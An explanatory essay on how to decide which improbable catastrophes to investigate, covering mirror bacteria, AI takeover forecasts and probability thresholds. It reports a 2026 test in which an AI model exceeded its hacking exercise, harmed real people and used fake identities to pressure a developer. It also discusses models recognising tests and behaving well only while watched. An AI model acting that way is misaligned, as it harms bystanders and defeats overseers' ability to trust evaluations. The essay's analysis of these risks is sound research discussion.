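The case for danger has three main parts. First, mirror bacteria might escape the immune system. The American Association of Immunologists' *AAI Members Among Those Calling for a Stop to Mirror Life Research* (2025) explains that human immune cells recognise microbes by binding to some of their molecules, almost all of which are handed. In experiments, mirror proteins have resisted being cut into the fragments that the immune system inspects and have not reliably triggered antibodies. The immune system clears the ordinary bacteria that regularly enter through small breaks in the skin and gut, but it might fail to clear mirror bacteria.

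Second, mirror bacteria might escape the viruses and small predators that limit ordinary bacteria. The Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, a co-author, told Harvard Magazine he was completely certain that ordinary bacterial viruses could not infect them. The paper describes escape from larger predators as less certain. Third, mirror bacteria could find food, because some common nutrients have no handedness.

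Adamala and colleagues give no probability of catastrophe. They say they cannot rule out lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They add that even a mirror bacterium that infected far fewer species could do unprecedented harm. Michael Kay, another co-author, said in a statement reported by IFLScience that there was too little information for a definitive estimate.

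According to the paper, mirror bacteria are also "at least a decade" away. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports an estimate that creating them would take 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars.

Countermeasures would remove more of the risk if people acted before anyone made a mirror bacterium. Once one had spread, new antibiotics or resistant crops might protect some people and farms, but nobody could treat all the world's forests, soils and oceans. Designers could make the first one dependent on food found only in laboratories, but that safeguard could fail by accident, or somebody else could remove it. People can avoid the whole danger by not making mirror bacteria, and they would lose little, because chemists can make the useful mirror molecules in other ways. People can wait until astronomers find a threatening asteroid before paying to deflect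 it, but they can prevent the danger from mirror bacteria this easily only while it is still hypothetical.

### Objections and replies

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror molecules, thinks the alarm is premature. Zhu (2025) reports that his group took nearly four years to make one large fragment of a mirror protein, and that nobody can yet assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. He also questions the argument about immunity. Bacteria carry complex sugars called glycans, whose handedness varies more than that of proteins or DNA, so a whole mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than isolated mirror proteins do.

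The warning's signatories largely agree with his first point, which is about timing. His second point, about the danger itself, remains unsettled. The immunologists' association lists other defences that may still work, including some antimicrobial peptides, which are small molecules that kill bacteria. It also reports a complaint from David Perrin, a chemist at the University of British Columbia, that the *Science* paper gave readers an inflated view of the danger although the technical report was more measured.

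Critics also doubt that mirror bacteria would thrive outdoors. At a US National Academies workshop in September 2025, a speaker presented data on a soil bacterium that grew far worse on mirror-image nutrients. In the slides, the speaker calls this example extreme but says there seems to be a huge growth defect in general. The speaker adds that many microscopic predators eat whatever they can swallow, and concludes that the probability of catastrophe is "likely much lower than has been argued".

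In *Mirror Bacteria Pose Unique and Extreme Risks*, a talk at the same workshop, Lenski replies that a population's growth depends on the difference between its birth and death rates. Suppose a mirror population gains 40% a day by dividing, much less than its ordinary competitors, and loses 30% to predators and other causes. It still grows by 10% a day and doubles in about a week. If it loses 50% instead, it shrinks by 10% a day and halves in about a week. Neither slow growth nor a lack of enemies is therefore enough to determine whether mirror bacteria are dangerous. Lenski adds that predators would get little nourishment from mirror bacteria, so they would not multiply in response to an invasion as they normally do.

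Neither side has measured the death rate of a mirror bacterium in soil or seawater. The critics have shown that the catastrophe is uncertain, which those who warn of it admit, but not that it is as improbable as a demon army. The biologist Andrew Ellington, who ranks it "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, still thinks it deserves more study.

### What to forbid

Most of the argument since 2024 has been about how much research to stop. According to ECOticias, nearly 100 experts signed a statement in February 2025 that nobody should create mirror life unless future work shows convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. Scientists met again that year in Paris and Manchester. Ornes reports that UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other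 large funders will not pay for research leading to a mirror microbe. The lawyer and bioethicist Alta Charo pointed out at the Washington workshop that nobody could enforce a UNESCO moratorium.

That workshop reached no consensus. Its proceedings, the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), list participants' views, including that evidence for assessing the threat is seriously lacking and that it is too early to settle on measures to reduce the risk. In July 2026, *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, by Parker, Crawford and colleagues, found that governments had still not set out any policy.

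The sharpest dispute is over the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery cells use to make proteins. Adamala would stop short of building one. Zhu has been trying to build a simplified one since 2016, because it could speed up the search for drugs. He proposes deciding on restrictions only after someone has assembled an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) reject this kind of step-by-step regulation because there are few reliable early warning signs.

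The first section's formula helps explain why people who disagree about the danger can agree on a narrow ban. Suppose again that the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, and that each restriction below would remove half the risk. The restrictions' costs, mostly from lost medical and scientific benefits, are invented.

| Restriction | Cost | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes a mirror organism | $10 billion | 1 in 5,000 |
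| Some enabling research stops as well | $100 billion | 1 in 500 |
| All research on mirror molecules stops | $1 trillion | 1 in 50 |

A sceptic might put a 10% chance on each of three steps: that someone would otherwise make a mirror bacterium, that it would then spread in the wild, and that its spread would be catastrophic. The combined probability is 1 in 1,000, which is high enough to justify the first restriction but not the other two. Someone who puts each step at 50% gets 1 in 8, which is above all three thresholds. Strictly, each wider ban should be judged by the extra risk it removes, which makes it harder to justify.

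Zhu's position resembles the sceptic's. He writes that forbidding the creation of dangerous organisms of either handedness "should be uncontroversial", but he objects to restrictions on basic research. Adamala and colleagues also want research on mirror molecules to continue, with limits on a few components that would bring a complete organism closer.

### Testing the parts

Astronomers could count craters to estimate how often impacts occur, but there are no past cases of mirror bacteria from which to calculate a base rate. Nobody can observe the whole danger without creating it, but researchers can test many parts of it separately.

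Because a chemical reaction and its mirror image proceed in the same way, an ordinary bacterium should grow on mirror-image food as a mirror bacterium would on ordinary food. Researchers can therefore do what the speaker in Washington did and estimate how a mirror bacterium would grow without making one. They can also expose immune cells to mirror-image proteins and sugars. Workshop participants suggested testing agreed mirror components in animals or in organoids, which are small pieces of lab-grown tissue.

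These tests could change decisions. Suppose one produces a reassuring result that is ten times as likely if the spread of mirror bacteria would not be catastrophic than if it would. The sceptic's probability for that step would fall from 10% to about 1%, and the combined probability would fall to about 1 in 9,000, too low to justify even the narrow ban. An equally strong alarming result would raise the probability for that step to 53% and the combined probability to about 1 in 190, which would justify stopping some enabling research too.

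A reassuring result can be more decisive than an alarming one, because the catastrophe needs every step to happen. But we could infer little about wheat or insects from a reassuring result about human immunity. As Zhu points out about glycans, a test of one component may also miss defences that work only against a whole bacterium. The three steps in the sceptic's calculation are also not fully independent. Predators and immune systems will both cope worse than expected if handedness matters more to living things than biologists think, and better if it matters less. Multiplying three separate guesses can therefore make the catastrophe look less likely than it is.

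Researchers can test detection in the same indirect way. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) describes a proposal, published in *Royal Society Open Science* in November 2026, to add fluorescent probes to a sample and measure which way the emitted light twists. A mirror organism should twist it the opposite way from an ordinary one. The researchers behind the proposal have not run any tests yet but plan to start with ordinary cells.

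### The danger of publishing a warning

The first section's calculation left out the risk that findings about a danger could help or inspire someone to cause it, which is called an information hazard. Sagan had a similar worry about asteroid deflection technology, but here an article can create the risk. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, publicity that raises its probability by one in a million does $100 million of expected harm. That is twice the value of even a perfect study at a prior of one in a million.

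*Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria: Feasibility and Risks* explains why it was published, while accepting that drawing attention to a threat is not always right. Well-meaning researchers were already working towards mirror bacteria with public money, and would probably have succeeded eventually if nobody had objected. Nobody could warn all of them in secret. Malicious people could do little with the warning in the near term, because making a mirror bacterium within a decade would take many skilled scientists and a budget like that of the Human Genome Project. The report argues for agreeing on limits while those barriers are still high.

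Suppose that without a warning, well-meaning scientists had a 20% chance of making a mirror bacterium within 30 years, and that the warning cuts this to 5%. Suppose it also raises the chance that someone malicious makes one from 0.5% to 1%, and that a malicious maker is ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe. The warning then removes 15 percentage points of accidental risk and adds the equivalent of 5 from malice, so publishing is right. If no well-meaning scientist were likely to make one, the same warning would only do harm. The argument for publishing therefore doesn't apply to dangers that only a malicious person would create.

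Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* quotes the geneticist George Church, one of the paper's co-authors, as saying that a sufficiently mischievous person could already start from published work. Zhu spent four years on a single fragment, which suggests that such a person would not get far alone. But if Church is right, the technical knowledge was public before the warning, and the warning mainly gave such a person a motive.

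Researchers can also publish a conclusion and withhold the details. Participants in Washington heard about a precedent from 2011, when two laboratories had made bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board first recommended publishing that this was possible but giving the exact mutations only to people who needed them. After the researchers revised their papers, the board recommended publishing both. Kalra and colleagues think secrecy about mirror life would be unworkable, since many countries have the materials and expertise, and would make rival governments suspect one another of developing a weapon.

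Investigators can still study a danger before deciding whether to publish. Esvelt, Relman and their colleagues consulted experts privately for more than two years and briefed officials in several countries before the paper appeared. If Relman had found a mistake at that first dinner, they could have dropped the subject without alarming anyone or giving anyone ideas. But privacy limited who could criticise the argument. The sceptical speaker in Washington complained that relatively few scientists had raised the issue without involving the wider community. Some of the best objections, including the one about glycans, became public only after the paper had called for a ban.

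## AI takeover: years of study without agreement on the probability

In an AI takeover, AI systems pursuing their own goals would gain control of what happens on Earth, and people could not stop them. This has never happened, so there is no base rate, as with mirror bacteria. But people would give up little by not making mirror bacteria, while some of the world's richest companies are competing to build more powerful AI. Researchers have studied the danger for well over a decade and have learned a lot about how AI systems behave. Yet informed people's estimates still range from about 0.1% for an existential catastrophe by 2100 to nearly 50% for a takeover within three years.

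### Overpopulation on Mars

In February 2015, a journalist asked Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, about warnings that AI might wipe out humanity. Ng said he did not work on preventing this for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People might have to deal with it one day, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now" (Splinter, *The case against killer robots*). He repeated the comparison at a conference a year later (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*).

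Ng saw no realistic path from the software of 2015 to a dangerous machine. Translation programs trained on far more text than any person could read still translated much worse than people, which suggested to him that human-level AI would need very different methods. He said dangerous AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, but that he did not know.

If he had been sure that it was centuries away, waiting would have made sense, because later researchers would know much more about the problem. His uncertainty about the date weakens that argument. Suppose someone in 2015 thought that human-level AI had a 5% chance of arriving within 20 years and, if it arrived, a 1% chance of leading to a takeover. The prior probability of a takeover is then 1 in 2,000. At that prior, in the first section's worked example, an imperfect study would be useful if it could produce evidence with a likelihood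 ratio above about 4, and a perfect study would be worth about $25 billion. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent only $10 million to $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020.

Ng's point about productivity is harder to answer. Nobody in 2015 could test systems that did not exist, and if no study could produce evidence as strong as such a test would give, none could settle the probability well enough to change a decision. The objection is much weaker now, because researchers can experiment on AI systems that make plans, write software and sometimes deceive people.

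Other sceptics focus on the burden of proof. Many arguments for expecting a takeover assume that AI systems will improve themselves faster and faster until they far surpass human intelligence. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad calls this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and he finds the evidence thin. Discoveries tend to get harder as researchers use up the easy ideas, and one slow step can hold up all the others.

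Thorstad is right to demand strong evidence from anyone who says a takeover is likely or who wants governments to halt an industry. But funders do not need proof of a danger before paying for a study, and failure to prove a danger does not establish how probable it is. If the advocates' arguments are worthless, people return to their priors, which differ enormously on AI.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

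In 2022 the group that became the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament to find out how far apart the estimates were and whether debate would bring them closer. More than 200 people took part over four months, including experts on AI or other dangers and superforecasters, who had excelled at predicting political and economic events in earlier contests. They forecast alone and then in teams, explained their reasoning in writing, and tried to persuade one another.

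*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, a blog post by someone who had been analysing the tournament's data, lists these estimates for AI:

| Event | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
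| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |

Extinction here means fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, neither group persuaded the other to change its long-term estimates much.

The gap matters only for some decisions. In the worked example, a $100 billion countermeasure that removes half the risk is worth buying at any probability above 0.2%. Both groups' estimates are above that, so both should buy it, and research into which group is right would not change the decision. If the countermeasure costs $1 trillion, as a long halt to AI development might, the threshold rises to 2% and only the experts should buy it. Extinction would cost far more than the example's $100 trillion, which would lower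 both thresholds.

The same blog post uses the superforecasters' figures to estimate how much reducing the risk is worth. It values an American life at $7 million and discounts future benefits by 3% a year. On these assumptions, removing one hundredth of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 would be worth $8.4 billion to the US government. The superforecasters' low estimates are therefore a poor reason to ignore the danger, though they may justify rejecting very expensive precautions.

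### Why the two sides still disagree

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study to find out why people disagreed. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and members of the effective altruism movement had suggested the worried experts, so the group does not represent AI researchers in general. Over eight weeks the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the typical worried expert spent 31.

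The sceptics and the worried experts estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even these small changes were not entirely due to argument. Of the six worried experts who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention that politicians and the public had started paying to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4.

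Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the disagreement, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years do not explain much either. The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the two sides from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

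It also illustrates how informative the better questions were. A sceptic who starts at 1% might think there is a 20% chance of a result that would raise their estimate to 3.4%, and an 80% chance of one that would lower it to 0.4%. Someone who starts at 25% might think there is a 20% chance of a result that would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and an 80% chance of one that would raise it to 29.7%. Even if the sceptic rose to 3.4% and the other person fell to 6.2%, their estimates would still differ by almost a factor of two.

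The institute found that much of the disagreement was about the longer term. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at almost all economically important mental work by 2100. But the worried experts expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in about 2045, and the sceptics in about 2450. The sceptics put the chance of some severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, not far below the worried group's 40%. They started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while the worried experts started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

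Philosophers have tried to calculate the probability instead of asking people for it, with no more success. Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne described four ways in which humanity might survive: AI never becomes extremely powerful, people ban it, its goals turn out to be harmless, or people can detect and disable dangerous systems. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the others have failed, the chance of disaster is

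0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows that this figure means little because it depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. People would probably use AI to supervise AI, so if the AI's goals are harmful, part of the supervision fails too. Allowing for that raises the answer to about 9.4%, and allowing for a similar link with a ban raises it to 10.4%. But there may be ways to survive that nobody has thought of. Adding four of those, again at 50% each, lowers the original answer to 0.39%. The highest and lowest answers differ by a factor of about 27, although both start from the same ignorance.

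### The record on the pace of AI

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, was about 2054. OpenAI published its AI's solution to one in September 2026. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, expected AI to score 32% on a benchmark of difficult mathematics by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

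People should therefore trust the superforecasters less about extinction, but the effect is smaller than it may seem. Someone who trusted the tournament's two groups equally would average their estimates and get 1.7%. If the actual pace of progress was three times as probable on the experts' general view of AI as on the superforecasters', that person should now give the experts three quarters of the weight, which raises the estimate to 2.3%. Faster progress than people expected in areas such as proving theorems is not in itself a sign that AI would seek power.

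The sceptics in the 2023 study have more to reconsider. Their estimate for this century was low partly because they expected AI to overtake humanity in about 2450. If that happens centuries earlier, some of the 30% chance of severe harm must also come earlier. Not all of that harm would be an existential catastrophe, but anyone who now expects the transition within decades needs a new argument for keeping the estimate for this century at 0.12%.

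Todd also found that most forecasters had been right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now. This fits *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), in which Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they think AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change, and they want governments to make society more resilient. Slow adoption protects well against sudden economic disruption but less well against a takeover, because a system that broke into computers on its own would not need anyone to adopt it.

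### Testing the models that exist

Researchers can learn far more about present AI models than about future ones. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network. The testers deliberately left the model connected to the internet, with its usual safeguards against hacking switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of the 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used false identities to pressure a real software developer to approve harmful code.

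Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, and allowing for chance, the true rate under those conditions is probably between 11% and 35%. More runs would narrow that range, but however many there were, they wouldn't establish the probability of takeover, which also depends on how capable later models become, what goals they have, and whether people notice in time.

Good results can be even harder to interpret than bad ones. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. One explanation is better training, and the other is that the newer models recognised that they were being tested. Suppose a trustworthy model passes a safety test 95% of the time, and an untrustworthy one that can recognise tests passes 90% of the time. A pass then favours trustworthiness by a likelihood ratio of only 1.06.

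In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report about its own models. A blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may notice tests more often than the company believes and that their abilities might change suddenly as they grow.

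Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's training and safeguards. They called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions.

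A finding that risk is low because the models are weak stops being reassuring once someone builds a stronger one. In November, METR published its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more private data than the first. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. This is some evidence against Thorstad's doubts about self-improvement, but it doesn't show that the improvement will keep accelerating.

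That month Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave some of the highest estimates of any prominent expert. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 10% in the coming year (Constantin, 2026) and near 50% within three years if the companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026). In a podcast interview, he gave a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, AI would be powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (Patel, 2026). If a takeover requires AI that powerful, his one-year figures imply that such AI would lead to a takeover about 30% of the time.

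Christiano's judgement about the coming year and METR's judgement about July can both be right, because they concern different systems. Nobody has a reliable way to infer one judgement from the other. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control, and that it is hard to put confident limits on the risk even a few months ahead.

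### How bad a takeover would be, and what could prevent it

Investigation has made the least progress on severity. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes Christiano's view that many people would quite probably die during a takeover or shortly afterwards, though he allows that humanity might survive. The tournament's two groups disagreed less about severity than about probability. Dividing each group's estimate for extinction by its estimate for the death of a tenth of humanity gives 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. Both groups therefore seem to think that an AI catastrophe would usually stop short of extinction. These figures are rough, and no experiment or historical record supports them, so the groups may agree only because they guessed in the same way.

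Researchers have many techniques for reducing the risk of AI takeover but little confidence in any of them. In the podcast interview, Christiano said no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). He hoped AI systems would help find a solution, and wanted companies to pause research on better algorithms until they could protect their models and secrets from theft.

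Research on whether a countermeasure works can be valuable to both sides of the argument about probability, so they don't have to settle that argument before funding it. For example, a $100 billion countermeasure might have a 20% chance of removing half of a $100 trillion loss and an 80% chance of doing nothing. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, the countermeasure isn't worth buying without further research, but a study that showed whether it works would be worth $18 billion. At the experts' 3%, it is already worth buying, and the same study would be worth $80 billion because it would have an 80% chance of saving them the $100 billion.

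Evidence about current models has already changed some decisions that did not require agreement on the probability of a takeover. The UK institute no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents.

Countermeasures can also backfire. Grossi describes a scenario in which a frightening accident leads governments to restrict AI, and research loses its funding. Some years later, someone builds a powerful system anyway, and the methods for supervising it are out of date. He compares this with nuclear power, where accidents held back the development of safer reactors. His example is speculative, but it means that the share of the risk a ban removes could be negative, and that estimating the risk could make the danger worse by prompting a badly designed ban.

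### Garfinkel's argument about speculative risks

In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel offers an explanation for why AI ranks so high among the dangers people worry about. He argues that for a few proposed catastrophes, a reasonable person who first hears the argument might give a 10% chance that the danger is major. If that person could study the question thoroughly, there would be about a 90% chance that the worry would fade. Thorough study is possible for some dangers, such as climate change, where scientists have tested models and measurements. With AI, Garfinkel thought, people had to rely on rough analogies and vague concepts. Worry about AI therefore remains while worries about the other dangers fade, even if AI is no more dangerous than they were.

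He does not call this irrational. He imagines two slot machines, each with a 10% chance of being the kind that pays. A gambler can look up the model number of one and will probably learn that it never pays. The other has no markings, so the gambler should keep playing it.

The arithmetic limits what sceptics can take from the argument. Suppose further study has a 90% chance of lowering an estimate from 10% to 1%. For today's estimate to be consistent, the other 10% of cases must raise it to 91%, since

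0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 91% = 10%

Someone who thinks they will probably become less worried has no reason to be less worried now, because the small chance of a large rise in their probability estimate offsets the likely small fall.

A reader of Garfinkel's post objected to the starting figure, arguing that most ideas that sound frightening at first soon look silly. If 99% of them deserve a probability of 1% after a closer look and the rest deserve 100%, the starting probability should be about 2%. Garfinkel replied that he meant only the few most plausible risks and would start below 1% for something like the collapse of honeybee populations. His argument depends on there being only a few such risks, because if the supply of dangers were unlimited, some would turn out to be both real and easy to study, and people would worry about those instead.

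The superforecasters' estimates for 2100 are a partial test of Garfinkel's claim. If the claim is right, the estimates should be higher for AI than for dangers that are easier to study.

| Danger | Kills more than 10% of humanity | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% |
| Disease, natural or engineered | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Natural events other than disease | 0.05% | 0.0043% |

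AI has by far the highest estimate for extinction, but nuclear war has a higher one for the lesser catastrophe. The extinction estimates fit his prediction, but they would look the same if AI really were the most likely to kill everyone, for instance because it could hunt down survivors. The estimates for the lesser catastrophe fit less well, though nuclear war has never killed a tenth of humanity either and is also hard to study.

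Events since Garfinkel wrote have not gone the way he thought most likely. Researchers have far more evidence about AI than they had then, and Anthropic's rating and Christiano's warnings now reflect more worry. Relman also became more worried after looking for a mistake in the argument about mirror bacteria. Neither case refutes Garfinkel, who allowed a one in ten chance of more worry and was describing a level of clarity that AI researchers still do not have. But both cases are a good reason not to assume that studying a danger will reduce worry about it.

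### How far the comparison with asteroids holds

The argument that the asteroid danger was large enough to justify investigation also applies well to AI. Before the asteroid survey began, the chance of an impact by a kilometre-sized asteroid within a century was about 1 in 7,000, and such an impact would probably not have killed everyone. The superforecasters' estimate for extinction by AI is about 27 times that chance, and worried experts consider the estimate far too low.

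AI researchers can't work through a fixed population of systems the way astronomers rule out asteroids one at a time. If they show that one model is harmless, they learn something about similar models, but they can't rule out a known share of all the systems that people will ever build.

The danger also changes while researchers study it, so a correct estimate can be out of date by the time it is published. An asteroid's orbit stays predictable for about a century. By contrast, METR's two reviews of the July 2026 models appeared in October and November, when the companies were already working on stronger ones.

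AI safety research, unlike an asteroid survey, may also affect the danger it studies. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model's behavior. It made models easier to direct, but it also helped make chatbots good enough to sell, which brought more money into building powerful AI. Warnings can have an effect too, and in the 2023 study three worried experts became less worried because politicians had started to listen.

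The astronomers' greatest advantage was being able to put off most of the spending until they found an object on course to hit Earth. Ng's advice to wait would be reasonable for AI too if researchers could count on a clear warning decades ahead. But a sufficiently capable system might behave well in every test until no one could stop it, in which case the first clear evidence of a takeover would come too late to prevent it.

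## Rules for choosing which far-fetched risks to examine

The scientists who worried about mirror bacteria and AI could point to known chemistry and working software. Most far-fetched dangers have much less support, and new ones are easy to invent. If a small chance of a huge loss were enough to justify a study, there would be far too many dangers to study with the money and experts available. Philosophers, regulators and economists have proposed several kinds of rule for choosing among them. Some rules set a probability below which people may ignore a danger, some test the argument for the danger, and some only determine which danger to examine first.

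### Dangers that anyone can invent

The objection to studying everything is only partly about cost. The argument for studying an improbable danger requires only a large potential loss and a prior probability above zero. An invented danger can have both, so anyone who accepts the argument for asteroids seems to have to accept it for every catastrophe someone could invent.

Suppose a critic lists a million ways the world could end, with no evidence for any of them. Their average probability can't be as high as 1 in 1,000 per century, because we would then expect 1,000 catastrophes a century. If the whole list has a 1% chance of containing a real danger, the items' average probability is about 1 in 100 million. In the first section's worked example, a perfect study at that prior is worth about $500,000. A million such studies at $1 million each would cost $1 trillion and be worth about $500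 billion.

In his blog post *Privileging the Hypothesis*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named the mistake of picking one item from such a list. He imagines a murder in a town of a million people, with no fingerprints and no witnesses. A detective suggests considering Mortimer Snodgrass because he could have done it, but so could everyone else, and the detective has no reason for naming him. Yudkowsky thinks this wrongs Mortimer even if the police only agree to think about him. If a witness later says the killer had brown hair, and Mortimer is the only brown-haired suspect they are considering, the police may decide that he is the killer. But if half the town has brown hair, the testimony only doubles the probability that he is guilty, to 1 in 500,000.

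Yudkowsky measures evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. A searcher looking for a diamond hidden in one of a billion boxes needs about 27 bits to narrow the search to ten boxes, and only about 4 more to have better than even odds of picking the right one. Most of the evidence is needed to find candidates worth considering. He concludes that anyone who asks others to consider a particular candidate should already have that evidence, and that "you can't disprove it" is no substitute.

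When a murder has a single culprit, evidence that one suspect is innocent makes the others more likely to be guilty. Dangers are different because several can be real at once, so asteroids would be just as threatening if mirror bacteria turned out to be harmless. Examining one danger does, however, leave less attention for the others.

Yudkowsky's argument still shows why two equally low priors can deserve different treatment. The prior on Mortimer's guilt is low because a million people are equally good suspects. The police would learn almost nothing by clearing him, since 999,999 others would remain. The sceptic's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for mirror bacteria was low because three unlikely things would all have to happen. Researchers can check each one, and a reassuring answer to any of them would remove most of the danger. Known immunology also gave Esvelt a reason to single out mirror bacteria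 before anyone had run an experiment.

Demon summoning is a less arbitrary risk than one invented on the spot, because many people believe in demons. But their belief is weak evidence, and they describe no mechanism whose parts anyone could test separately.

### Cut-offs based on probability

The simplest way to shorten the list is a de minimis threshold, a probability below which people may ignore a risk. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) gives many examples from American regulation. The Environmental Protection Agency considers stricter limits on an industry's emissions of a cancer-causing air pollutant if those emissions raise the most exposed person's lifetime cancer risk by more than 1 in a million. Building codes are typically designed to keep buildings standing in all but the most extreme earthquakes, such as those that come once in 475 years.

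A threshold for global catastrophes has to allow for everyone being at risk at once. In *My adventures in demonology*, Sandberg considers two figures:

- **1 in 10 billion.** Fewer than 10 billion people are alive, so a smaller chance of killing everyone amounts to less than one expected death.
- **10⁻⁴⁶.** The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that extinction would prevent more than 10⁴⁶ possible future lives. If those lives count, the expected loss falls below one life only when the probability is below 10⁻⁴⁶.

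Sandberg is satisfied with neither threshold. He points out that nobody would apply the "less than one expected death" standard to a chemistry experiment, because an experiment with an even chance of killing the chemist would pass, at half an expected death. The lower figure would require a detailed investigation of almost everything. Even a 1 in a trillion chance of a demon army would be 10³⁴ times too high to ignore. Sandberg's example of a risk below this figure is everyone on Earth dying of natural causes in the same year.

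The two figures differ by a factor of 10³⁶ only because one counts people who might live in the future. Whether to count them is an ethical question that research on asteroids or demons cannot settle.

The philosopher Martin Peterson doubts that any exact probability can serve as the threshold below which risks can be ignored. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, report that he asks why people should ignore a lifetime risk of 1 in a million but not one that is 0.001% higher. He also rejects ignoring every artificial risk no larger than the natural risk of the same kind, because natural risks such as radon gas can be well worth reducing. He likewise rejects ignoring harms that nobody could ever detect, because detection depends on how common the harm already is. If a chemical gives 0.5% of people a fatal disease, doctors will notice if the disease is otherwise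 unknown but not if 10% of people die of it anyway, although the chemical kills just as many in both cases. Peterson concludes that the threshold exists but is vague, so people can recognise clear cases on either side of it.

Lundgren and Stefánsson think that no probability threshold for ignoring risks works, vague or not, because of a dilemma about how many people to consider together. Suppose a new chemical gives each person a 1 in a million chance of dying, and 50,000 villages of 100 people each decide whether to allow it. Each village has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a death and might reasonably ignore that risk. If every village ignores it, there is a 99% chance that somebody dies, and a near-certain death is not negligible. The alternative is to apply the threshold to everyone together, including people in later years, and to account for other chemicals that people may introduce. Nobody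 can do that calculation, so the threshold no longer saves any work.

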